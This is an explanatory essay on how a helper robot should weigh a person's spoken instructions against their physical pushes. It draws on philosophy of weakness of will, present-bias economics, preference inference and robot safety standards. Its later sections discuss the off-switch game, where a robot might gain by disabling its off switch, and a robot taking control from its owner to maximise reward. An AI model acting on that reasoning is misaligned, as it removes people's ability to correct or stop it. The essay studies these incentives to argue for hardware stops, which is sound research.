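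All these percentages are based on how well an agent predicts people's later choices. That is reasonable for lotteries, where nobody was showing off and the prize was small, but it favours the agent that learned from earlier choices. If someone makes the same mistake in both parts of the experiment, the choice-based agent gets credit for predicting it. If their prompt describes how they would rather choose, the other agent loses points for following it. Ellis and Huang note that where people are tempted by immediate rewards or want to look good, their true preferences may be unclear, and so may the right way to score an agent.

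Suppose the coffee drinker's hand slips in the same direction every time they push the arm. Their past pushes will predict their future pushes almost perfectly, and their instruction, "Keep the coffee away from my laptop," will predict them badly. If robots were scored on how well they predict pushes, one that ignored the instruction would score higher, even though it would spill coffee on the keyboard. Similarly, Alice's record of eating cake would predict very well whether she eats cake tomorrow, but it wouldn't show whether the toast would be better for her.

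## What if the person is acting against their own judgment?

In the morning the person told the serving robot to keep the biscuits away, and in the afternoon they pull its arm towards the tin. They may have changed their mind, or they may still think the biscuits are a bad idea while they pull. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether people can really act against their own judgment.

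### Can people do what they think is worse?

Socrates thought people could not act against their own judgment. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports his view that people act against what is best only through ignorance, because it would be strange if something else could master a person's knowledge and "drag it about like a slave". Aristotle replies that this contradicts the observed facts, but his own explanation of them concedes a good deal to Socrates.

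His explanation is that people can have knowledge without using it, as they do when they are asleep or drunk. Suppose someone accepts a rule against tasting sweets, also believes that sweet things are pleasant, and notices that a biscuit is sweet. They still have the rule and could apply it to the biscuit, but appetite, which can move the body, draws them towards the pleasure instead.

Aristotle also warns against relying on what people say in this state. Drunk men can recite the verses of Empedocles, and he compares the words of someone in the grip of appetite to an actor's lines. If he is right, "I really shouldn't", said while pulling the robot's arm, is weaker evidence of a judgment than the same words said in a calm moment.

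The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes R. M. Hare's modern version of Socrates' denial, which holds that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves doing it, if one can. On this view, a person who says they ought to leave the biscuits and then takes one either couldn't help it or meant only that other people would disapprove of taking it. A robot designed on Hare's theory would treat every free and deliberate pull as the person's real judgment.

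J. L. Austin replied with an example. An ice cream pudding is served at a college dinner, divided into one segment for each diner, and Austin, who loves ice cream, takes two. He doesn't snatch or lose control of himself. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. A robot therefore can't identify temptation by looking for jerky or violent pulls.

In an influential 1970 paper, Donald Davidson defined this kind of action by three conditions. The person acts intentionally, believes that another action is open to them, and judges that the other action would be better, all things considered. He then set out two plausible principles that seem to make it impossible:

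- If people judge one action better than another, they want to do it more.
- If they want to do it more and believe they are free to do either, it is the one they will do, if they intentionally do either.

Davidson's solution is to distinguish judging that an option is better "all things considered" from concluding that it is better. The detective Hercule Poirot may notice that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, the person at the biscuit tin may judge that their reasons, taken together, favour leaving the biscuits, without concluding that leaving them is better. The two principles apply only to that conclusion, which the person never reaches. The person acts irrationally, because they ignore what they take to be the balance of reasons, but they don't contradict themselves.

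Most later philosophers think this doesn't cover every case. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend, without apparent hesitation, that it would be best to stop, but keeps drinking. Davidson and Bratman still agree that a person can do something freely and on purpose, such as pulling the robot's arm, while sincerely believing at that moment that they shouldn't.

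### Broken resolutions and unwanted desires

The morning instruction is harder to classify as akrasia, because akrasia requires that the person still hold the judgment when they act against it. Richard Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, separates acting against a judgment from abandoning a resolution, an intention people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. He describes a meat-eater who accepts every argument for giving up meat but has never intended to do so. This person is akratic, but Holton wouldn't call them weak-willed. He reserves that term for people who unreasonably drop a resolution because of the desires it was supposed to defeat.

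Telling a robot to keep the biscuits out of reach could be a resolution of this kind or a way of saving them for guests.

| What the person thinks in the afternoon | Purpose of the instruction | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The biscuits are fine to eat, because the guests have cancelled | To save them for guests | A change of mind |
| The biscuits are fine to eat, because they look so good | To resist temptation | Weakness of will without akrasia |
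| The biscuits are a bad idea | To save them for guests | Akrasia without weakness of will |
| The biscuits are a bad idea | To resist temptation | Akrasia and weakness of will |

If the robot asks, "Do you still want me to keep them away?", the people in the first two rows will both sincerely say no. Holton points out that a new desire can change a person's judgment as well as their behaviour, so an answer given in front of the tin may be honest and still be a result of the temptation. The robot would do better to ask what the instruction is for when it receives it in the morning.

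Philosophers dispute whether Holton has described what people ordinarily call weakness of will. Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, report experiments suggesting that several factors affect how people use the term. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* argues that akrasia is the more basic failure, and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with akrasia. Whatever the failure is called, the robot needs to determine whether the person expected this temptation when they gave the instruction.

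In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to determine what they do. A willing addict wants the drug and is content to want it. Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to take it.

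The willing and the unwilling biscuit eater may pull the robot's arm in the same way. The robot's reward function has a weight for biscuits but no way to represent the person's wish that the weight were lower. The person can easily say so, which is a reason to let words add something that the robot can't learn from the pull. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why it should outrank the others. The robot's designer also has to answer why the wish to want biscuits less should outrank the desire for biscuits.

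### When the act is wiser than the judgment

Acting against one's own judgment can also be the right thing to do. Aristotle gives the example of Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles. Odysseus persuades him to tell a lie, but he can't bear to go through with it, and Aristotle says he deserves praise for giving it up.

Philosophers now usually discuss Huckleberry Finn as an example of this. Huck believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, because he thinks Jim is Miss Watson's rightful property. When the chance comes, his affection for Jim stops him. Huck acts against his own judgment, but that judgment is terrible because it leaves out his friendship with Jim and gives great weight to a property right that nobody should have.

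Nomy Arpaly argued in 2000 that acting against one's own judgment can even be rational. A person's best judgment, she wrote, "is just another belief". She describes Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but she discounts all this whenever she reconsiders. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgment but in line with most of what she believes and wants.

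Defenders of the traditional view answer that Emily still reasoned badly, because she concluded that she should stay and then left. Leaving was right, but that doesn't make her reasoning good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these defenders can admit that a person's judgment about what to do may be wrong. That admission is enough for the robot, because it has to decide whether the person should have the biscuits and doesn't have to judge their reasoning.

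Suppose the person had said, "No food for me until tonight, whatever I do," and by mid-afternoon is shaky and faint. If they reach for the biscuits while still believing they should hold out, a robot that always sided with their considered judgment would keep food from someone who needs it. In Emily's case, a possible warning sign was that her feelings kept pointing the same way for months and she kept explaining them away. If a robot sees a person break the same rule week after week, it has some evidence that the rule is bad, though someone with a sensible rule and a persistent temptation would do the same.

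### Present bias

Economists have a simple model of why people reverse their decisions. Under present bias, people value anything that comes later at only a fraction of what it would be worth to them now. Economists write this fraction as β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the noisily rational model, so call it b. In the full formula, the weights on benefits today, tomorrow and the day after are:

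1, b × δ, b × δ²

The number δ (delta) is an ordinary discount for each day of waiting. Over a few days it is close to 1, so it can be left out. With b = 0.5, a person chooses between 6 units of benefit tomorrow and 10 units the day after:

| When they decide | The 6 units | The 10 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | Wait for the 10 |
| Tomorrow | 6 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | Take the 6 |

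The benefits are the same as the day before, but the preference reverses because the 6 units are now immediate and no longer lose half their value. A discount that takes the same percentage for each day of waiting can't cause this reversal. If each day reduced a benefit's value by 10%, the 10 units would be worth more than the 6 both today (8.1 against 5.4) and tomorrow (9 against 6).

The 6 units could be the pleasure of eating the biscuits in the afternoon, and the 10 units the benefit, felt the next day, of having gone without them. If "now" means the next few minutes, the reversal can happen within a day. In the morning both benefits are in the future, so the person prefers to go without, by 5 to 3, and sincerely gives the robot its instruction. In the afternoon they prefer the biscuits, by 6 to 5, and deliberately pull the arm.

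A robot that knows b is 0.5 can learn from both the instruction and the pull. The instruction implies that going without is worth more than 6 to the person, and the pull implies that half that value is less than 6, so the value is between 6 and 12. A robot that doesn't know b can't set the upper limit, because a person with b = 0.1 would pull the arm even if going without were worth 59.

### What gym members expect of themselves

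Some of the best-known evidence that people misjudge their future behaviour comes from gym contracts. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month in their first months. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, they lost about $600 on average.

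In a survey, gym members predicted 9.5 visits a month, but actual attendance averaged 4.17. Monthly members canceled, on average, more than two full months after their last visit. People on monthly contracts, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a full year.

Present bias can explain this in two ways, depending on whether people know they have it. Economists call those who know sophisticated and those who don't naive. A sophisticated member might buy a monthly contract on purpose, because free visits make it easier to go, but would also cancel promptly. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's calculations, a sophisticated member who rarely attends delays cancelling by less than 15 days on average, even at b = 0.5. A naive member with b = 0.7 keeps expecting to cancel tomorrow, and the predicted delay matches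 the 60 days or more in the data.

The study doesn't prove that self-control is the problem, because members who overestimated how efficiently they would organise their lives would behave the same way. Pressure from sales staff could explain some of the contracts, though not the survey predictions. Members of one health insurance plan who took the monthly contract paid more than $10 a visit, even though they had a written offer of $6 a visit.

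People paid for their gym contracts, yet an economist who inferred attendance from the contracts alone would have concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week, about double the actual rate. People's choices can therefore conflict with each other, as well as with what they say, even when money is at stake. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* reports a similar gap among 836 new members of another gym, who predicted three visits a week but were averaging one after eight weeks.

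The robot's owner could be naive in the same way. Someone who expects to ignore the biscuits all afternoon has no reason to ask for help in the morning. So the robot can't take their silence to mean they will be happy with whatever they eat. DellaVigna and Malmendier cite three studies of real behaviour that put b between 0.5 and 0.8. In the biscuit example, a person gives in if b is below 0.6, so only some people in that range would give in.

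### Inferring what a tempted person wants

A robot whose model of people includes temptation can sometimes infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman demonstrated this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) with a simulated walker looking for lunch. The choices include a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops, one right beside the route to the café.

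Their program considers many possible walkers, each with its own preferences among the places, beliefs about which are open, level of random error and strength of bias. A walker may be unbiased, naive or sophisticated. The program uses Bayes' rule to work out which walkers best explain the observed path.

Suppose the walker heads for the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to the other doughnut shop, which was closer, and someone who much preferred the café would have kept going. The path therefore fits a naive walker who likes the café somewhat more, just as the biscuit eater's behaviour put the value of going without between two limits. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes would take a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

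In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and reached the café by the long route on the third. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips thought the walker did. A program that did not account for temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as an error.

Both figures are close to even, and with a margin of error of seven points, the people may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues also had no independent way to know what the walker wanted, so they could only check the program against human opinion, and they say the field needs a better standard. But the example does show why counting choices isn't enough, since one detour to avoid temptation can outweigh two visits to the doughnut shop.

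Temptation is also only one explanation. In another experiment, people saw a single trip and knew nothing about the walker. They more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open, or just liked that doughnut shop better. Temptation was the top explanation among a different group, who knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen the walker choose the café before.

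Telling the robot to hide the biscuits is like taking the long route to the café, because the person accepts some inconvenience to avoid a later choice. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the person still thinking the biscuits are a bad idea and to their having changed their mind. Suppose also that someone who has changed their mind pulls the robot's arm on 90% of afternoons.

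| How the robot explains a pull by someone who still objects to the biscuits | Chance of such a pull | Belief that they still object |
|---|---|---|
| A slip of the hand | 5% | 5% |
| Temptation | 60% | 40% |

The second robot remains unsure, and has a good reason to look for more evidence before it drops the instruction.

### How many biscuits are too many?

The robot might try to learn from how much people eat. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps to explain why this can fail. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it.

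Their model, which is about social media, divides each person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the next item. System 2 looks ahead. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. System 1 reaches for another with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness, whether or not system 2 has had enough. If each item is worth v while system 2 wants it, and consuming it always costs W in time or other benefits, then on average:

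items consumed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items that system 2 wanted, and the second part covers the rest. If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 stays away altogether. Applied to biscuits, with v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Biscuits | q | p | Average number eaten | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
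| Satisfying for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Irresistible | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If a robot switches from plain biscuits to either of the next two kinds, the average number eaten rises from five to six. The person is better off with one kind and worse off with the other, but the robot can't tell which from the number eaten. If it keeps choosing more moreish biscuits because people eat more of them, consumption rises until the person suddenly gives up biscuits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises consumption leaves the person with no net benefit.

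The model also explains why someone who empties the tin every time might tell the robot to hide it. People use system 2 to decide whether to have biscuits around, so that decision is better evidence of what they want on reflection than anything they do once the tin is open. But banning every food that is hard to stop eating would be a mistake too, because people often enjoy those foods.

The researchers have not tested the model on data. It also has a value judgment built in, because they explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. The same formulas could equally describe someone whose overly cautious system 2 keeps them from doing what they actually want.

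### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

A robot can't avoid that value judgment by observing more behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

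The simplest example is an anti-rational person who has the opposite weights from the careful person in the coffee example and always picks the worst option by their own standards. The careful person gives the long route a reward of 2 and the route across the laptop a reward of 1, and picks the long route.

| Person | Reward for going round | Reward for going across | Rule for choosing | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
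| Careful | 2 | 1 | Pick the best | Round |
| Anti-rational | −2 | −1 | Pick the worst | Round |

The robot should go round the laptop to help the first person and across it to help the second. More observations won't tell it which person it is helping, because the two would behave identically in every situation. The noisily rational model has the same problem. Reversing the signs of β and every weight leaves each probability unchanged, so both people go round 73% of the time when the size of β is 1. Robots that use the model avoid the problem only because their designers assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is good for them.

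Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists usually rule out absurd ones, doesn't rule out the anti-rational person. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding just two minus signs to a program for the careful person makes it describe the anti-rational one. Some equally useless explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do.

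A sensible account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. The researchers argue this informally. As evidence, they point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from biases.

Without further assumptions, the robot's regret could be large. Whatever it does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

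People can guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as rational and which wants are plausible. Evans and colleagues' program also relies on such assumptions. It allows for naive and sophisticated walkers, but not for a walker who seeks out the lunch they like least.

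Even a biased person's behaviour can reveal a lot under the right assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions that people make without knowing all the facts, and gives conditions under which an observer can work out exactly how someone weighs one kind of mistake against the other, even if they decide imperfectly.

### Does it help to ask?

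Asking the person what they want seems an obvious way out, but speech is also behaviour. The robot now has to work out how the person's wants lead to their words as well as to their actions. Two very different people would give the morning instruction and then pull the arm:

| What the person really wants | How they speak | How they act |
|---|---|---|
| To go without biscuits | They say what they want | They give in to temptation |
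| To eat biscuits | They say what sounds good | They do what they want |

Like Alice, both will keep pulling the arm and will repeat what they said if the robot asks again. Each new piece of evidence fits both explanations equally well, so the robot's belief doesn't change.

The robot needs an assumption about how what people say relates to what they want. One reasonable assumption is that people usually mean an instruction when nobody else is listening and they will have to live with the result. If so, the person who told the robot not to give them biscuits while alone in their kitchen probably did want to avoid them, while the person who said it in front of their doctor may not have. The assumption could be wrong, and the robot can't confirm it from what people say, because it would first have to trust what they say.

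The person's opinion of their own rationality has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on details as trivial as the order of the questions. Looking inside the person's head wouldn't necessarily help either. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who bets against someone she finds attractive. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his confident manner that he holds the winning hand. Brains don't have labels that would show which explanation is right, and even if her mind were a computer program with clearly labelled steps, an observer would first have to know that the labels meant what they seemed to mean.

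In practice, nobody needs to take the anti-rational speaker seriously. A robot can start by assuming that people usually tell the truth and usually act in their own interests. But when someone's words and actions conflict, the robot needs information about which assumption is more reliable in that situation, and the designer has to supply at least some of it.

A designer who is too confident that people are irrational creates another danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot trying to maximise a person's reward would gain by taking control away from them whenever they choose badly. Their formulas don't include a person's right to decide for themselves. A robot that concluded biscuits were bad for its owner would have a reason to hide them, even if the owner had never asked it to.

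### Can people bind themselves in advance?

A robot's resistance is less troubling if the person asked for it beforehand. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to bind him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Philosophers and doctors call an arrangement like this a Ulysses contract. Some people with recurring mental illness, for example, authorise in advance treatment that they expect to refuse during an episode.

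"Keep the biscuits away from me this afternoon, even if I reach for them" is a small Ulysses contract. Unlike someone giving a plain instruction, the person has predicted that they may reach for the biscuits, so doing it is weak evidence that they have changed their mind.

People can also try to bind themselves by making a resolution. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, describes resolutions as intentions that a person can't rationally revise on a whim. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects to Holton's account, on which a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to reconsider it. Temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. A robot isn't tempted by the biscuits, so it can keep to the plan when its owner can't. This makes it a more effective restraint than willpower, but also a more dangerous one if the plan was bad.

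But coming first doesn't make the morning instruction wiser, so why should it override what the person chooses in the afternoon? In the morning they aren't hungry and give up nothing by forbidding the biscuits. They may not have known that lunch would be late or that a friend would bring homemade shortbread. Holton accepts that some resolutions should be abandoned. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, it would be stubborn to continue.

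One reply is that the person holds the morning view for more of the time. With b = 0.5, they prefer to go without the biscuits when asked the week before, the evening before or at breakfast, and change their mind only when the biscuits are within reach. The next day, they would rather have the 10 units than the memory of 6. This supports the morning view but doesn't settle the matter, because the one moment when the person disagrees is also the only moment when they can enjoy the biscuits. Someone who always put the long term first might put off every pleasure.

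Ulysses had a stronger case for being held to his earlier orders than someone who tells a robot not to let them have biscuits. He knew what the song would do to him, the alternative was death, and his crew could untie him once the ship had passed the island. A ban on biscuits has much lower stakes, and without an end date it could outlast the reasons for it. A robot should therefore give more weight to a commitment if the person described the temptation accurately, set a time limit and listed exceptions, such as a missed lunch. It can also decline to fetch the biscuits without using force to stop the person from getting them.

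Present bias suggests a way for the robot to distinguish temptation from a change of mind. When the person pulls its arm, the robot could offer to bring the biscuits in an hour. Suppose a tempted person still values going without at 10, while someone who has changed their mind now values it at only 4. With b = 0.5:

| Person | Biscuits now, or go without | Biscuits in an hour, or go without |
|---|---|---|
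| Tempted | 6 against 5: takes them | 3 against 5: declines |
| Changed their mind | 6 against 2: takes them | 3 against 2: accepts |

The delay removes the advantage of immediacy, so the tempted person goes back to their morning decision and the other person still gets their biscuits. This is a prediction of the model, and it depends on an hour being long enough to count as later. The delay would also be wrong for someone faint with hunger, who would accept the offer but shouldn't have to wait. A tempted person who accepted would face the same choice again in an hour, with the biscuits in front of them, so the robot would have to go by the answer they gave before the wait.

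## Should words or actions have priority by default?

The robot can gain time to find out what the person wants by offering to bring the biscuits in an hour, but not when a hand is already moving its arm. So the designer has to decide beforehand what the robot will do when the words and the push disagree and it can't tell why. The robot could follow the hand, the words, the latest signal, the signal with better evidence behind it, or whichever option is safer and easier to undo.

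Each rule has to determine both who controls the arm now and what the robot remembers for the next trip, and it may get only one of them right.

### Yielding without learning

A robot can let a person move its arm without changing its estimate of what they want. Under impedance control, this happens automatically. A learning robot can do the same if it records the push, the time and an image of the scene, then waits for more evidence before changing its feature weights.

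*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a related result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who treated an interruption as a forced change in how an agent chooses its actions. Within certain limits on how often people interrupt, some learning methods still find the best behaviour for their original reward function. Like impedance control, this suits only a robot whose reward function is already right.

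Following a push and learning from it are separate decisions, and each combination suits some situation:

| | Learn from the push | Don't learn from it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it | The owner has pushed the cup across the shut laptop every morning this week | The owner steers the arm around something the camera can't see |
| Stop instead | The owner pulls a full kettle towards their lap because the tea is late | A toddler hangs on the arm |

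In the kettle example, the robot should hold still, but it can reasonably conclude that the owner wants tea sooner.

A robot often loses little by waiting to learn whether a push signals a lasting change. Suppose that crossing the laptop on later trips does an average of 9 units of harm if the owner still wants it protected, while going round does 1 unit if they don't, because they have to push again. The robot should switch routes only if the chance that they want a lasting change is above 90%. If it starts at even odds, and each push is three times as likely from someone who wants a lasting change as from someone who doesn't, it will switch after the third push. This assumes that each push is fresh evidence, which would not be true if the owner's hand slipped the same way every time.

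### The hand or the words?

The case for giving actions priority is that the person is present, can see the scene and is making an effort to change something. A robot that resists may also hurt them. Following the hand was plainly right in the computer-disassembly trial, where a supervisor steered the arm clear of an obstacle its camera couldn't see. Losey and colleagues come close to defending this rule, since their robot treats pushes as intentional and lets them override its earlier weights. The rule fails when someone stumbles against the arm.

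Words can describe things that a push can't, such as tomorrow, an empty room, a condition ("only while the lid is open"), or the person's own future pushes, as in an advance commitment about biscuits. A robot that follows its owner's words over their pushes will keep the coffee away from the laptop if the owner's hand slips. But if the owner is steering it away from an obstacle it hasn't seen, it will push back and hit the obstacle.

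It is hard to find anyone who argues that words should always take priority. Some software tends to prioritize them, though, as Claude did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment.

The explanations for the push across the laptop give a rough test of both rules. The table leaves out temptation, where the right answer is disputed.

| Explanation | Hand wins, now | Words win, now | Hand wins, next time | Words win, next time |
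|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete words | Right | Wrong | Right while the laptop is shut | Right while it is open |
| Clumsy push | Wrong | Right route, cup too high | Wrong | Right route, cup too high |
| Hidden obstacle | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Change of mind | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Words for show | Right | Wrong | Probably right | Probably wrong |
| Someone else pushed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

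Following the hand gives the right movement now in four of the six rows. For the next trip, following the hand works better in only two rows, following the words works better in three, and one depends on the lid. These numbers count explanations, and nobody knows how common each explanation is in real kitchens. Still, there is a much stronger case for letting the hand guide the current movement than for letting it change the robot's memory.

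### What safety standards require

Factories already use a narrow version of the rule that physical actions take priority over words. The technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes hand guiding, in which a worker steers a robot that carries a heavy box. The robot moves only while the worker directs it and holds down a switch called a hold-to-run control, so a worker who bumps into the arm without pressing the switch doesn't steer it. A household robot could have a grip that serves a similar purpose. Pushing the grip would steer the arm, and pushing anywhere else would only stop it.

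ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself and has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the complete installation, including the tool and the object the robot carries. It requires integrators, the firms that install robots, to assess the risk of contact between moving parts and workers. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular use of a robot can be tested as safe for working with people. For example, an arm that is safe when it carries a sponge may not be safe when it carries boiling water.

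The 2025 revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2016) still lists that document as published but due for revision.

OSHA's manual explains the rules on contact and stopping in more detail, although it is based on the previous edition. (The United States has since adopted the new one, as van der Hoeven (2025), in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, reports.)

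- Contact: under power and force limiting, a moving robot may touch a worker if the force and pressure are too low to injure them. Designers must prevent or avoid contact with sensitive areas such as the face, temples and throat.
- Monitored stop: the robot stands still with its power on while a worker is in its space. Any movement it makes triggers an immediate stop. It may restart by itself once sensors confirm that everyone has left.
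- Manual mode: a worker programming the robot from inside its space holds a three-position switch in the middle position. In any other position the robot can't move, and its speed never exceeds 250 millimetres per second.

Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German research institute, gives examples of the pain thresholds in part 2: 220 newtons for the belly and 280 for the hand and fingers, in collisions that don't clamp the person. Speed greatly affects the force. When the institute halved the time a humanoid robot's hand took to strike downwards, the force reached about 500 newtons.

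A robot arm that resists a 20-newton push stays far below these contact limits, so it could meet them and still ignore what the person meant by every push. The clause headings in both parts of ISO 10218 cover stops, operating modes, hand guiding and contact, but none concerns what a robot should infer about a person's wishes.

The coffee robot also falls outside the standard, which applies to workplaces where only working adults are allowed near the robot. It excludes household products, healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments. But ISO noted in 2016 that the safety principles in ISO/TS 15066 could be useful for other kinds of robot.

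### The latest signal

A third rule is to follow the person's most recent signal, whether it was speech or action. This is appealing because people learn as they go, so their latest signal can draw on everything they knew before and whatever they have noticed since. Thierauf and colleagues' robots follow this rule when someone says "Actually, use the Beta desk".

In English law, the Wills Act 1837 lets people revoke a will by making a new one or by tearing up the old one, but tearing it up counts only if they meant to revoke it. By that standard, a person could cancel a spoken instruction by pushing the robot's arm, but only if they meant to cancel it, so stumbling against the arm would not count.

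Giving a push priority over an earlier instruction works better as the instruction gets older. Suppose an instruction has a 5% chance each day of no longer reflecting what the person wants, and a push has an 80% chance of reflecting a lasting wish. After four days, there is an 81% chance that the instruction still holds, so it is slightly more reliable than the push. After five days, the chance is 77%, and the push is more reliable.

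If a robot always followed the latest signal, a person could not ask it in the morning to help them resist temptation, because pulling on its arm in the afternoon would override the request. The robot would also treat every new signal as replacing the previous one, even a push that only means "slow down".

The robot may get the order of a person's words and actions wrong, because speech can take seconds to process, as it did in the QuickLAP pilot study. If a person says "stop" and then nudges the arm, the robot may detect the nudge before it has processed the word. It needs to order signals by when the person started them.

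### Should a robot let people stop it?

The rules so far assume that the robot will accept being overruled. The off-switch game is a simple model of when a robot that wants to help has a reason to accept it. The robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the game as starting with a random draw by Nature that sets the value of the action, and only the person knows the result.

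Suppose the action is worth +4 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth an average of (4 − 6) ÷ 2 = −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth an average of (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e:

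value of waiting = ½ × 4 × (1 − e) − ½ × 6 × e = 2 − 5e

Waiting is better than switching off as long as the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting earns −0.5, halfway between the payoffs for acting and switching off. The robot gains from the person's control only if their decision depends on whether the action is good, so a switch that trips at random doesn't help it.

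The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it should tolerate:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 2 − 5e | 40% |
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 − 4.8e | 50% |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 − 4.2e | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 − 4.02e | 1.5% |

At 60%, acting and switching off are equally good, so anyone who does better than chance can help, but at 99% almost nobody can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions are close to random, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

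Real mistakes probably do less harm than a fixed error rate implies, because people make fewer of them when more is at stake. In the noisily rational model, a very erratic person (β = 0.1) would stop the good action 40% of the time and allow the bad one 35% of the time. Waiting would still earn 0.13, slightly more than switching off.

The calculation uses the robot's own confidence, which may be wrong. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that an action is right when the real chance is 50%. It may act and earn −1 on average, when waiting for a person with a 10% error rate would have earned 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't get much done.

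They also point out that in their model, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With another source, a robot might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it can and then deciding for itself. The coffee robot's other source is the spoken instruction. If the instruction makes it 90% sure of its route, the table implies that it should let a hand stop it only if that hand is wrong less than 14% of the time. A robot that trusts the words more has less reason to let anyone stop it. This is a good argument for building the stop into the hardware, so that stopping doesn't depend on what the robot believes.

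### Obedience or inference?

The fourth rule is to follow whichever signal has better evidence behind it. QuickLAP's confidence weighting is one version. The argument for it is that any fixed ranking of actions and words ignores information, such as how clear the sentence was or how often this person's hand slips.

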